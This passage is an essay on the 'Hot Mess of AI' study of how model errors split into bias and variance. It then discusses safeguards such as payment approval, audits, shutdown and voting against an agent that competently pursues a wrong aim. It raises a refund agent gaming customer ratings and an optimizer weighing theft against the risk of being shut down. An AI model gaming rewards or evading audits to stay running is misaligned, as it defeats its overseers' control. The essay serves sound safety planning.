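"The Hot Mess of AI" reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed aim of staying switched on, though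 it fits the idea that the question didn't settle which character the model would play.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer and shorter runs on each question. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may instead reason for longer because its reasoning has already become confused.

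As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. The larger models also made fewer errors on all the questions. Suppose a small model has a bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.08 and 0.12. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 40% to 60% even though the larger model's answers vary less, so a rise in this measure doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

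In another experiment, networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistency). This is evidence against the idea that copying a perfect optimizer soon produces one. But the networks learned only to predict the next step from the program's own path, so they had no practice in recovering from their own mistakes. Training that rewards the final result might teach them to recover.

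Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. If bias and variance were equal at first, averaging 32 answers would reduce error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%. However, Hägele and colleagues note that many actions in the world are irreversible, and an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

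Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for tasks like theirs, in which developers want the right answer and reward it. But a system with a constant aim can still produce varied results, just as a programmer who always wants to fix a bug may fail in a different way each time. They also worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as systems become more capable. The refund agent is such a case, because customer ratings are a poor substitute for good service, and a better agent might simply become more reliable at getting good ratings.

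For long tasks with clear right answers, growing inconsistency is therefore the best supported of the three accounts, at least for models released by 2025. Results on those tasks are much weaker evidence of what a system will do when its reward differs from what its developers intended.

### Planning for a competent optimizer

A company can plan for an AI agent that skillfully pursues an aim of its own even if it thinks such an agent is unlikely, just as an engineer can design a footbridge to hold a packed crowd without predicting that one will come.

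Suppose a company could require human approval for its agent's large payments at a cost of $100,000 a year. Without approval, the company would lose $50 million if the agent were a competent optimizer with the wrong aim. Approval is worth the money if the chance of having such an agent is above 0.2% a year. A manager who thinks the chance is 1% should require approval, even though she is 99% sure she doesn't have such an agent.

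Friedman defended false assumptions because they lead to accurate predictions, while the manager defends hers because an unnecessary safeguard costs much less than a missing one. Evidence that AI systems mostly fail at random can lower the probability she gives her assumption without refuting it. If that probability were one in a million, approval would prevent an average loss of only $50 a year. So she still needs a forecast, although a rough one may be enough.

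She also has to limit what the imagined optimizer can do. If she assumes it can get past any safeguard, the assumption doesn't help her choose between safeguards. She can instead assume it will make the best use of the accounts and permissions it has, and then ask which permissions to remove.

Safeguards against a competent optimizer don't necessarily prevent other kinds of failure. Suppose a company audits 5% of payments and shuts down any agent it catches stealing. An optimizer that values staying in operation 100 times as much as one theft would not steal, because its expected loss is five times its gain. But an erratic agent that sends 2% of payments to the wrong account will keep doing so, because the threat of shutdown has no effect on its mistakes.

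Majority voting reduces random errors but does not correct a wrong aim shared by every copy of the agent. If three copies choose an account for each payment and each independently errs 2% of the time, at least two will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. Hägele and colleagues suggest putting more effort into preventing unpredictable accidents, rather than only defending against coherent malicious behavior. A planner can follow that advice and still require human approval, which can catch careless payments as well as dishonest ones.
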